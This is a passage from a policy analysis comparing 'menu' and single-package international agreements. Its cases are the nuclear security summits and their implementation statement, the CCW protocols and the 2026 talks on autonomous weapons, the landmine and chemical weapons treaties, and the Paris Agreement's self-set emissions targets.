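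The country profiles list both promises and completed actions. Algeria's entry includes a commitment to use only low-enriched uranium and the security perimeters it had set up around three research centres. Argentina's list of progress includes hosting the first planning meeting for the Seoul summit. Many of the 935 items had clearly happened by 2018, but neither document gives the most important figure, the number of promises that states kept.

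### Uranium is easier to check than culture

A promise to remove all highly enriched uranium is among the easiest security pledges to check, because it has a definite end point and the material usually goes to another country, which knows what it has received. Poland, for example, promised that it would finish removing its stock in 2016. In September 2014 it sent 53 kilograms to Russia with American help, its tenth such shipment since 2006, and it completed the removal in September 2016. At each stage, outsiders could compare what had left with what remained.

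A clear goal also makes failure visible. In 2012 Belgium, France, the Netherlands and the United States set out to end the use of highly enriched uranium in European production of medical isotopes by 2015. They issued no update at the next summit, but an executive of the company that ran the Dutch plant told a White House meeting that the plant would not convert until 2017. A research group at the University of Texas, whose coordinator was at the meeting, publicised the delay. Nobody could deny that the date had slipped, but the group blamed the company for refusing American help, while Dutch and American officials blamed technical problems.

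Security culture is much harder to assess. It means whether people at a nuclear site take threats seriously and follow the rules when nobody is watching. A government that pledges to improve it can report that it has held a workshop or opened a training centre, but neither shows that guards behave differently. The IAEA has developed a method for measuring security culture, which Indonesia planned to try at its new training centre. But the method is a self-assessment, so the answers still come from the organisation being assessed.

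### The 2014 statement on strengthening implementation

In 2014 the three host countries (the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands) proposed a joint statement that was the summits' most ambitious attempt to deal with this problem. It addressed a gap in the physical protection convention, which lets each state set its own standard. Thirty-five of the 53 participants signed it at The Hague.

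Subscribers make four commitments. They endorse the IAEA's basic principles for a national nuclear security system. They agree to "meet the intent" of the agency's more detailed recommendations in their own rules, which can turn voluntary international guidance into binding national law. They agree to keep improving by assessing themselves, inviting periodic peer reviews and acting on the results. Finally, they promise that the people responsible for nuclear security are "demonstrably competent".

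The original signatories also agreed to take at least one further action from a list of more than a dozen before the 2016 summit. The statement was therefore a small menu, with a common core of four items and a minimum of one choice from the list. It was still fairly loose, because a state can meet the intent of a recommendation without following its wording, and each government judges for itself whether it has done so.

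In a peer review, outside experts from the IAEA and other countries examine a state's rules and the protection of its sites, at that state's invitation. Their findings are sensitive because a list of weaknesses would help a thief. The IAEA's *IPPAS Follow-up Mission Report* on the Netherlands, from a visit in early 2012, is marked highly confidential, but it appears on the Dutch government's official publications site.

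A government can still tell the public how it responded. The Netherlands' 2016 *National Progress Report* describes new rules on physical protection that took effect in 2011 and presents them as a response to one of the reviewers' recommendations. This is better evidence than an ordinary self-report because outside experts had first identified what needed to change. But it depends on a government being willing to invite criticism and then discuss it.

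Reviews are also infrequent. Holgate (2025) reports in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* that the IAEA carried out only three in 2024, compared with five or six a year before the pandemic. If all the missions went to the 39 current subscribers, each would have one about every 13 years at the 2024 rate, or about every seven at the pre-pandemic rate. Some subscribers may arrange reviews in other ways, but this is a slow cycle for a commitment to continuous improvement.

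### Who has joined, and who has not

The three hosts wanted the statement to remain in use after the summits ended. In October 2014 the Netherlands sent it to the IAEA on behalf of all 35 signatories (IAEA, *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands*, 2014). The agency distributed it to every member as an information circular, INFCIRC/869. A member state can have such a document circulated without negotiating it with the others. Any IAEA member can now write to the agency's director general to subscribe to the statement or to report on its progress. By March 2015 none of the 35 had sent a progress report.

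Jordan became the first country to join outside the summits, in November 2015, according to the White House's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*. China and India joined at the 2016 summit, bringing the total to 38 by the White House's count (2016). They were the most important additions because both have nuclear weapons. By joining, China agreed to let international experts evaluate its nuclear security periodically, according to the Belfer Center's *China Makes Significant Nuclear Security Pledges at 2016 Summit*. A European official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Obama Hails Nuclear Security Milestone* said the two countries had "finally stepped up".

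Switzerland joined in February 2020, bringing the total to 39. Even the list of subscribers is somewhat unclear. *Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*, from the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), a professional body, includes Switzerland but omits China, India and Jordan.

Holgate found in June 2025 that no country had joined for at least five years. Unless one has done so since, 14 of the 53 summit participants are still outside:

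- Russia and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons
- Argentina and Brazil
- Egypt, Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa
- Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand

Some of these countries were active in other ways. Indonesia, for instance, led the work on model legislation, and South Africa ratified the amended physical protection convention in 2024. Their absence means that they have not promised the other participants to follow the IAEA's guidance or to invite reviewers, not that they neglect nuclear security.

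All 39 subscribers took part in the summits. None of the well over 100 IAEA members that did not take part has subscribed. The statement has been open to them since 2014, and subscribing requires only a letter, so the procedure can't explain much of their absence. States seem to have subscribed mainly when a summit gave their leaders a reason to, and only one has done so since the last summit.

### Would a treaty have been easier to check?

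Checks were also weak outside the menu. The physical protection convention is a single package, and it has no verification measures either. Its parties must tell the IAEA which laws they have passed to carry it out, and the agency must pass this information on. But only a small portion of parties complied under the original convention, according to Kees Nederlof, a former Dutch sherpa who contributed an essay to the 2018 report. He adds that the IAEA is reluctant to say how many comply.

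Nederlof suggested that a questionnaire could inform the first review conference of the amended convention, then due in 2021, but he expected resistance because states might fear disclosing their shortcomings. He thought that replies would have to be voluntary. By contrast, almost every government at the summits produced a voluntary progress report. The two kinds of report covered different things, but the comparison suggests that governments sometimes disclose more for a meeting of leaders than under a legal duty that nobody enforces.

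### What the menu left out

The summits' largest omission was the material in military programmes, which no gift basket did much to address. In her essay for the 2018 report, Holgate argues that forums open to every state are poorly suited to the subject. Fewer than ten countries have such material, and the other countries have not been able to explain exactly what they expect of those that do. The United States publishes some information about how it protects its weapons material, and Britain and France publish rather less. Holgate suggests that these three countries coordinate what they disclose, then bring in China and Russia, and eventually the other nuclear-armed states.

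This staged menu would not require anyone to reveal the layout of a weapons store, but outsiders would still depend on what governments chose to tell them.

Plutonium from civilian power programmes was another gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2023) reported that these stocks were growing even as civilian holdings of highly enriched uranium gradually fell. The summits produced many more pledges on highly enriched uranium, which research reactors could replace with low-enriched fuel.

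### Why Russia stayed away in 2016

In October 2014, Russia was the only one of the 53 participants to miss the first planning session for the final summit. A few days later, its foreign ministry said Russia would not take part in the preparations. It argued that states had carried out most of their commitments and that the summits had "nearly exhausted their agenda" (Reif and Horner, 2014, *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting*).

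Russia's main complaint was about the action plans. The organisers wanted the 2016 summit to hand its work to five existing bodies: the United Nations, the IAEA, Interpol and two groups of governments that work against the spread and terrorist use of weapons of mass destruction. Small working groups would draft a plan for each. *Russia to Boycott 2016 Nuclear Security Summit* (Bradley and Jacobson, 2014) quotes a Russian statement objecting that the hosts of earlier summits had special privileges in this process, and that a country that disagreed with them would have no say in plans for organisations to which it belonged. In January 2016 a ministry spokeswoman called the plans an attempt to impose the opinion of "a limited group of countries" (TASS, *Moscow slams organizers of fourth Nuclear Security Summit*).

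Russia also had other motives for withdrawing. It had seized Crimea earlier in 2014, and a diplomat familiar with its position told The Moscow Times that the "changed political atmosphere" had contributed to the decision. The diplomat added that Moscow already had reservations at the Hague summit. Kenneth Luongo, a former American energy official, traced the withdrawal back to 2013, when Russia insisted on narrowing an older programme of nuclear cooperation with the United States.

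Still, Russia's procedural complaint had some basis. Officials from several countries confirmed to Reif and Horner that some other states had objected too. Holgate's reply, that planning meetings existed to resolve such objections, was fair, but the complaint points to a limit of menus. A state that declines a gift basket on training centres takes on no obligations. But states cannot simply opt out when a willing group starts to set the agenda of an institution they share, because a plan for the IAEA affects every member, including those that had no part in writing it.

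Luongo saw an advantage in Russia's absence, because he thought Russia had obstructed the previous two summits and the other countries could now do more. China and India did join the implementation statement that year. But Russia had the most nuclear material of any country, and it was also a member of the bodies that were supposed to continue the work.

### After the last summit

The leaders ended the series partly because they were tired of it. At the last summit, they approved the five action plans. 39 governments also set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group of senior officials, according to the founding statement in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2016). The group was meant to keep the sherpas who had prepared the summits in touch and to admit countries that had not attended. The IAEA would hold ministerial conferences every three years, and the US government hoped governments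 would bring pledges to these as they had to the summits.

This hope failed at the first attempt, the IAEA conference in December 2016, where few governments brought new pledges despite months of American diplomacy. Holgate reports that the arguments came mainly from countries that had been the most active at the summits. They disagreed, as before, about funding, military material and disarmament. The IAEA's larger membership, about 170 countries compared with about 50 at the summits, therefore does not seem to be the main cause. Less than two years after the last summit, Holgate wrote that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised.

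Her 2025 paper describes a much more serious decline. It calls the contact group "moribund". The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which had its own action plan, has stopped work because the United States and Russia could no longer lead it together, though a new forum has replaced it. Another of the five bodies has shifted its focus to chemical and biological weapons. Eleven summit statements became IAEA circulars, and most are dormant, but the one on insider threats has continued to attract new members.

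Funding followed a similar pattern. Contributions to the IAEA's nuclear security fund rose from about €18 million in 2011 to €47.5 million in 2016, but both the fund and its group of donors are now shrinking. At the IAEA's 2024 conference on nuclear security, opponents of a larger role for the agency blocked agreement on the conclusions. Groups of states still issued two new joint statements there, so the practice of offering gift baskets has partly survived.

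Public reporting has also declined. At the 2016 summit, 51 of the 52 participants had issued reports. In 2023, only 24 of 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had reported on their progress in the previous two years, according to figures Holgate cites from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's nuclear security index. The gap is large, though the two groups of countries differ.

In the 2023 index, the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points. NTI found that eight countries had increased their stocks over the previous three years, among them France, India, Pakistan, Russia and Britain. The main finding of the latest edition, published in September 2026, is that the countries most responsible for advancing nuclear security "are retreating" while the risks grow, although NTI also sees new leaders emerging. The launch notice, NTI's *Agenda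 for a New Era of Leadership* (2026), warns that the risks are outpacing the world's readiness to manage them.

Holgate helped to run the summits and later worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so her account and the index are not entirely independent. It is also hard to say how much of the decline comes from the loss of the summits, because the pandemic interrupted cooperation, Russia attacked and occupied Ukrainian nuclear sites, and the United States has cut its own programmes. Holgate adds that some loss of attention was natural, because governments had permanently removed many of the risks.

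The changes that lasted best were those that needed no further action. Countries that gave up their uranium have not had to renew that decision every two years, and an amended treaty remains in force when leaders lose interest. All new research reactors now use low-enriched uranium. Peer reviews, training, funding and reports need continued effort, and most have weakened. This is roughly what one would expect if a regular deadline had prompted much of that effort.

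Even on uranium, the summits could not affect states outside them. By mid-2025, after Israel and the United States had attacked Iran's nuclear sites, other countries could not be sure where about 400 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium was or whether it was secure.

### Could the format work for disarmament?

In 2024 the Arms Control Association proposed using the summit format for nuclear disarmament. The format is appealing because the established disarmament forums are largely stuck and a summit lets willing governments announce something by a fixed date. But the nuclear security summits did well partly because their organisers chose to leave disarmament to other forums. Even then, it caused trouble whenever officials had to agree on a text.

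Tobey's explanation for the summits' success, that a state loses nothing by securing its own material first, does not apply to dismantling weapons. Suppose two rivals each pledge to dismantle 100 warheads. If only one keeps its word, it may be less safe, so each will want proof that the other is acting. A state's own progress report cannot provide that proof. Inspections might, but they would have to cover some of the most secret sites in each country, and the summits never had inspectors even for civilian sites.

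Some disarmament pledges would suit the format better. A nuclear-armed state could disclose more about how it guards its weapons material, as Holgate suggests, without losing much if its rivals did not follow. States without nuclear weapons could pay for research into ways to verify that a warhead has been dismantled. These steps would be useful, and a deadline might well lead states to take them sooner.

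Actual reductions would probably require a joint pledge in which rivals made equal or at least balanced cuts and allowed each other to check them. Leaders could announce such a deal at a summit, but their negotiators would first have to reach it. The deal would have to include Russia, which refused to attend the 2016 summit even though the commitments sought there were far less demanding.

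## The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons: an arms treaty with optional protocols

In 1980, 30 years before the first nuclear security summit, governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which uses a menu to limit weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. The convention itself contains only general provisions, such as how states join and how they can add new rules. The bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) explains.

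The treaty text published by the United Nations requires a state that joins to accept "any two or more" of the protocols and allows it to accept others later. The convention had 128 parties in mid-2026. The figures for each protocol come from UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*.

| Protocol | Year | Subject | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect | 121 |
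| II (original) | 1980 | Landmines and booby traps | 96 |
| II (amended) | 1996 | Landmines and booby traps, with stricter rules | 107 |
| III | 1980 | Incendiary weapons | 117 |
| IV | 1995 | Lasers designed to blind | 111 |
| V | 2003 | Unexploded weapons left behind after a war | 99 |

The minimum of two protocols is easy to meet. Protocol I has the most members, and it bans a kind of weapon that no army relied on. Protocol IV bans blinding lasers, and governments agreed on it before any army had made them a regular weapon. A state could therefore join with these two protocols and change almost nothing about how it fights. Protocol V requires work and money, because its members must record where they fired explosives and help clear those that failed to go off. It has 22 fewer members than Protocol I.

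### Which military powers skipped which protocols

The United States, Russia, China, India, France and Britain have accepted every protocol. Britain was the last of the six to do so. In 2020 the campaign group Article 36 complained in *Why won't the UK protect civilians from unexploded bombs?* that Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council outside Protocol V. Britain's ratification took effect in November 2024, according to a paper it submitted to the other parties (United Kingdom, 2024).

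Other military powers have been more selective, as the state-by-state table from UNODA shows:

- Israel has not accepted the protocols on incendiary weapons and unexploded weapons.
- Türkiye has not accepted those two or the original landmine protocol.
- South Korea has not accepted the protocols on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, or the original landmine protocol.
- Saudi Arabia has accepted neither landmine protocol.
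- Japan has not accepted the protocol on unexploded weapons.

Iran and North Korea have not joined the convention at all. Egypt signed it in 1981 but never ratified it.

The American record is a good argument for letting states choose among protocols. The United States joined in 1995 with the minimum of two, on undetectable fragments and landmines, and had accepted all the others by 2009. Had the treaty also required it to accept the protocol on incendiary weapons, it would probably have stayed out for much of that time. Even in 2009 it attached a reservation to that protocol, keeping the right to use incendiary weapons on military targets among civilians if it judged that other weapons would do more harm. States that accept the same protocol may therefore have different obligations.

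### Three states in one war

States at war with each other may have accepted different protocols. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, the rules applied to nobody if even one of the states at war had not joined. Article 7 of the CCW instead requires states that share a protocol to follow it towards each other, even if another state in the war has not accepted it. If that other state declares during the war that it accepts and applies the protocol, the protocol's members must follow it towards that state too.

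Suppose three states are at war and all have accepted Protocol I. State A, like Russia, has also accepted both landmine protocols and the incendiary protocol. State B, like Cuba, has accepted the original landmine protocol and the incendiary one. State C, like Israel, has accepted both landmine protocols but not the incendiary one.

| States | Landmine rules between them | Incendiary rules between them |
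|---|---|---|
| A and B | Original | Yes |
| A and C | Amended | None |
| B and C | Original | None |

The protocol prohibits State A from dropping firebombs on a military target inside one of B's towns but not inside one of C's, although the general rules that protect civilians would still apply there. Civilians in C have less protection because of their own government's choice.

Mines also raise a practical problem, because nobody can know in advance which enemy will step on one. State A must use detectable antipersonnel mines against State C but not against State B. A careful army would follow the strictest rule everywhere, but others could argue afterwards about which rule applied.

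The convention originally covered only wars between states and some wars of national liberation. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars, but only 90 of the 128 parties have accepted the change. The amended landmine protocol covers civil wars under its own terms. Pakistan has accepted that protocol but not the 2001 amendment, so the convention restricts Pakistan's use of landmines in a civil war but not its use of incendiary weapons.

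### Two landmine protocols at once

The original landmine protocol banned attacks on civilians with mines but did not require mines to be detectable or to stop working after a time. By the early 1990s mines were killing or maiming thousands of people a year, many of them in civil wars that the protocol did not cover.

The 1996 amended version was much stricter. Antipersonnel mines must contain enough metal for common detectors to find them. If an army lays them outside fenced and guarded areas, at least nine in ten must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. States that could not immediately meet some of these standards could delay compliance for up to nine years, as China and Pakistan did.

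Under the convention, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so the original and amended landmine rules both remain in force. About a dozen states, including Mexico and Cuba, have accepted only the original version, while South Korea and Türkiye have accepted only the amended one. Under the general law of treaties, a state that joins after an amendment normally counts as a party to the old text in its dealings with states that kept it. Without a rule like this, Mexico and South Korea would have no obligations to each other on landmines, although both have accepted landmine rules.

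A state that has not joined a protocol is not necessarily reluctant to restrict the weapons it covers. Mexico, for example, has banned antipersonnel mines altogether under a separate treaty that is far stricter than either protocol.

### Why supporters of a ban left

By 1996 dozens of governments wanted a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. But the conference that wrote the amended protocol worked by consensus, so the states that relied on mines could block it. That October, Canada hosted a meeting of governments that favoured a ban and challenged them to sign a treaty within 14 months. They negotiated it in Oslo in 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula, among other changes, and refused to sign when the others would not agree. Members of the landmine treaty may not use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines.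 They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land.

Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, followed the same course. In 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway began separate talks that produced a treaty in 2008. In 2011 the United States and others proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states opposed it, partly because it would have given legal cover to the newer weapons, and they preferred no protocol to a weak one.

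These treaties changed what their members did. Britain reported destroying 2,401,324 antipersonnel mines, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *United Kingdom* page. It had used cluster munitions before it joined, but it destroyed 190,828 of them, containing 38.7 million smaller bombs, according to The Monitor's *United Kingdom* profile. No CCW protocol requires its members to destroy stockpiles in this way.

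Participation is harder to judge. The landmine treaty is more demanding than the amended protocol and has more members, about 160 compared with 107. But the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel are outside both the landmine treaty and the cluster munitions treaty, which has about 110 members. Many members of the two treaties had few of these weapons to give up.

Supporters of the bans argue that the stigma also restrains states that never joined. The US record partly supports this argument. The United States had almost stopped using antipersonnel mines, but it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved sending antipersonnel mines in 2024.

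The problem of mutual restraint eventually led five states to leave the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never given up its mines. All five are still parties to the CCW's amended protocol, as is Russia. The menu therefore had the benefit of keeping some limits in place between them after the five had left the stricter treaty.

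### Reports without inspectors

The CCW has no inspectors. Members of the amended landmine protocol must report by 31 March each year on matters such as mine clearance and national laws, and UNOG's *CCW Amended Protocol II Database* makes the reports public. Governments report on themselves, as they did at the nuclear summits. The protocol also requires members to punish people who break its rules and to consult one another about problems.

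In 2006 the parties added a compliance procedure for the whole convention, which relies on consultation, national reports and a pool of experts. The procedure gives nobody the power to inspect a country that objects. When human rights groups reported incendiary weapons falling on Ukrainian towns, no CCW body could investigate, even though Russia and Ukraine had both accepted the protocol on such weapons.

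### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a single package. Its members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and they cannot attach reservations to any of its articles. Each must declare its weapons and relevant factories within 30 days of joining. A permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks the declarations, monitors the destruction of weapons and inspects chemical plants. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

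By the mid-2020s it had 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were the only UN members outside it.

| Treaty | Form | Members | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Menu | 128 | All six |
| Landmine treaty | Single package | About 160 | None |
| Cluster munitions treaty | Single package | About 110 | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Single package | 193 | All but Israel |

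A treaty therefore does not always need a menu to attract reluctant states. The chemical treaty requires far more of its members than the CCW does, yet it has 65 more of them. Members with chemical weapons also had to give them up. They declared about 72,000 tonnes and had destroyed all of it under inspection by July 2023. Russia alone destroyed about 40,000 tonnes.

But the treaty had advantages that other single packages may lack. By 1990, before the global treaty existed, the United States and the Soviet Union had both concluded they could do without most of their chemical weapons and had agreed to destroy them. Equal terms also helped, because each could see that its rival was giving up the same weapon. This matches the laboratory finding that people offer more when a common rule binds everyone. States that stayed out also faced limits on buying certain chemicals, which gave governments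 with a chemical industry a reason to join.

The negotiations still took more than a decade. They were held in the Conference on Disarmament, which worked by consensus, so a consensus rule does not make a deep treaty impossible if the main powers want one.

Other single-package treaties have been less successful at attracting great powers. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which also bars most reservations, has 172 parties according to the United Nations' *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026), but the United States is not one of them.

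The terms of the chemical treaty are also somewhat less uniform in practice than on paper. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Russia missed the final 2012 deadline for destroying its stocks by five years, and the United States missed it by eleven.

Some members have also broken the treaty. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but hid part of its programme. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in several attacks in 2017 and 2018. In 2018 a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW confirmed the agent's identity, and Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.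 The United States has also accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops.

Inspectors could not prevent any of this, and Syria's main penalty within the OPCW was losing its voting rights and some other privileges in 2021. But the treaty did provide a body that could collect samples and publish findings. Without one, the Syrian case would have been a dispute between governments, much like the one over incendiary weapons in Ukraine.

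### Autonomous weapons: the options

Since 2014 the CCW's parties have discussed whether to regulate lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. They gave the work to an expert group open to all parties. The group's 2023 mandate was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (UNODA (2025)).

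The group adopted its elements on 4 September 2026, its chair later told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. It had worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", according to GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The Doha trade round followed almost the same rule. States can choose which of the CCW's protocols to join, but they negotiate each new one as a single package.

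Under the elements, states should keep these weapons under responsible human command and limit the types of target, the area and the length of an operation. Where feasible, people should be able to switch the weapons off. The International Committee of the Red Cross objected that the text mostly restated general principles of existing law, because the group could not agree on what to ban. It wanted bans on weapons that target people and on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports these positions in detail and compares the proposals for the next stage.

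| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted in November 2026 | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

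The United States argued that states could update a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that the proposal for a protocol by 2028 came from Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the review conference's committees.

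On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, passed a resolution urging the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

### How the review conference ended

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November. Procedure had already hampered the convention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the entire 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. This time Russia objected to the agenda and the rules of procedure, and the conference never adopted either. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules.

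*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. Supporters of a treaty first proposed a protocol, then an instrument with a "presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements". By two in the morning they were asking only to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three neither was in the text. Løvold openly criticises the consensus rule, but the conference president, Julien Thöni, also told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

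The expert group will now write the instrument, still by consensus. In 2028 it is to recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. Thöni called it a significant achievement, but the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

Türkiye has declined three of the CCW's protocols and could decline another, yet it told the expert group that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript. It also stated for the record that the report's references to human judgment "do not establish new legal standards". These statements suggest that a state might block a protocol it could decline because the protocol could change how courts and other governments read the existing laws of war, which bind every state. A new protocol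 could also attach a stigma to the weapons, as the landmine treaty did. As with the action plans at the nuclear summits, declining would not protect a state from these effects.

The consensus rule removes much of the benefit of a menu. Optional protocols let willing states go further than reluctant ones, but the reluctant states can still block a protocol from being adopted.

Supporters of a treaty have two ways around this. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, points out that under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, now 65, can require a negotiating conference open to all states. But the same article requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same way governments adopted the original convention, which was by consensus, so the veto might return. The other way is to negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did. Some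 governments also discuss military AI at separate summits.

Japan's position shows a possible drawback of negotiating outside the Convention. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it argued that effective rules require the participation of states with advanced technology, and therefore consensus. China abstained in the October vote, while Russia and North Korea opposed the resolution. If Japan joined a new treaty and all three stayed out, it would be bound while its most heavily armed neighbours would not, as 日本時事新聞 notes. Such a treaty could still change what its members build and buy, but it would do little for a country worried mainly about its neighbours' weapons.

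## The Paris Agreement: every state sets its own target

States can decline any of the weapons convention's protocols, but they must first agree on the text of each one. The Paris Agreement of 2015 gives them more freedom, because each state writes its own target for greenhouse gas emissions without needing anyone's approval. Governments negotiated only the rules around the targets, such as when to submit them and how to report on them. This procedure is called "pledge and review".

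The Paris Agreement operates under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty. The agreement's members share the aim of keeping global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. No rule divides the necessary work among them.

### What the treaty requires of everyone

The obligations shared by all parties are mostly procedural. Under UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, each party "shall" submit a target, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), every five years. It must also give enough information for others to understand the target, pursue domestic measures with the aim of meeting it, and report regularly. Each new target "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition".

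A state must submit a target "that it intends to achieve", but it does not break the treaty if it tries and falls short. The rule on progression is the weakest part of the core, because the text uses "will" instead of "shall" and assigns nobody to decide whether a new target is stronger.

Each state decides almost everything else, including the size of its target, the starting year and the gases covered. The treaty says developed countries "should" set targets for the total emissions of their whole economy. It only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time.

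### Kyoto's negotiated targets

Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments bargained over each other's emissions targets. They aimed for an average cut of 5 percent from 1990 levels across the countries with targets, and each could make its offer depend on what the others offered. The United States accepted a 7 percent cut, much more than it had wanted, according to legal scholars cited in Harstad's *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2020).

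| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the targets | Governments, by negotiation | Each state for itself |
| States with targets | 37 | Nearly all |
| Developing countries | No targets | Targets of their own choosing |
| Legal duty to meet the target | Yes | No |
| Penalty for missing it | A stricter target in the next period | None |

The Kyoto Protocol was stricter, but it did not keep countries committed to its targets. The United States never ratified it. Canada withdrew in time to avoid a penalty, and Japan and Russia were among the countries that refused targets for the second period, which began in 2013. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) note in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* that a country could also have postponed the penalty indefinitely. By 2013, China had become the world's largest emitter,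 and Kyoto had never given it a target.

Harstad used the bargaining model described earlier to ask when the countries that would take part in either kind of treaty should prefer the looser one. With 195 possible members, the looser treaty is better for these countries only if they number 28 or fewer. Kyoto had 37 countries with targets in the 1990s, and the European Union had 28 members at the time of the Paris conference. The model fits the switch from Kyoto to Paris well, partly because Harstad chose the weight that states give to one another's welfare so that the model would predict 195 members.

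### Why the targets are hard to compare

Before the Paris conference, the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 40 percent and the United States by 26 to 28 percent. The EU measured its cut from 1990 and the United States from 2005. American emissions had grown by roughly 15 percent between those years, so a 27 percent cut from the 2005 level is a cut of only about 16 percent from the 1990 level. The American deadline was 2025 and the European one was 2030.

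Other states did not promise to cut total emissions. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, point out that some pledges were for emissions per unit of economic output and others for emissions relative to a forecast. Some states also counted reductions they would buy abroad.

Targets per unit of output, or intensity targets, can sound much stronger than they are. Suppose a state promises to cut its emissions per unit of output by 40 percent over ten years, and its economy grows by 5 percent a year. Output rises to 1.63 times its original level, so total emissions end at 1.63 × 0.6, or 0.98, of where they began. The state has kept its promise and its emissions are only about 2 percent lower. The result also depends heavily on growth:

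| Annual growth | Total emissions after ten years |
|---|---|
| 3 percent | 19 percent lower |
| 5 percent | 2 percent lower |
| 7 percent | 18 percent higher |

A state that promises to cut its emissions by 40 percent in absolute terms must do so however fast its economy grows. If its economy grew by 5 percent a year for ten years, it would have to cut its emissions per unit of output by 63 percent.

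The intensity target may still require effort. If emissions per unit of output would have fallen by 20 percent without any new policy, total emissions would have grown by 30 percent, and the target prevents about a quarter of those emissions. An absolute cut may require no effort at all. Russia promised to keep its emissions 25 to 30 percent below the 1990 level, but they had already fallen further when Soviet industry collapsed. The depth of a target is also hard for outsiders to judge, because governments have good reason to exaggerate what they would otherwise have emitted.

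China, which had relied on intensity targets, announced an absolute target in 2025. It promised that by 2035 it would reduce emissions to 7 to 10 percent below their peak, but did not say how high the peak would be.

Unlike nuclear security pledges, climate targets can be added up, at least roughly, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. Analysts can convert the targets into tonnes and see how far the total falls short of the common aim, even if they cannot say which states are doing their fair share.

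States' choices can also undermine one another. If one country pays for a wind farm in another, both might want to count the avoided emissions, so the treaty forbids double counting. It has no such rule for what economists call leakage. When some countries restrict emissions, factories may move to countries with weaker targets, and lower demand may make fossil fuels cheaper for everyone else.

### What reviewers may not do

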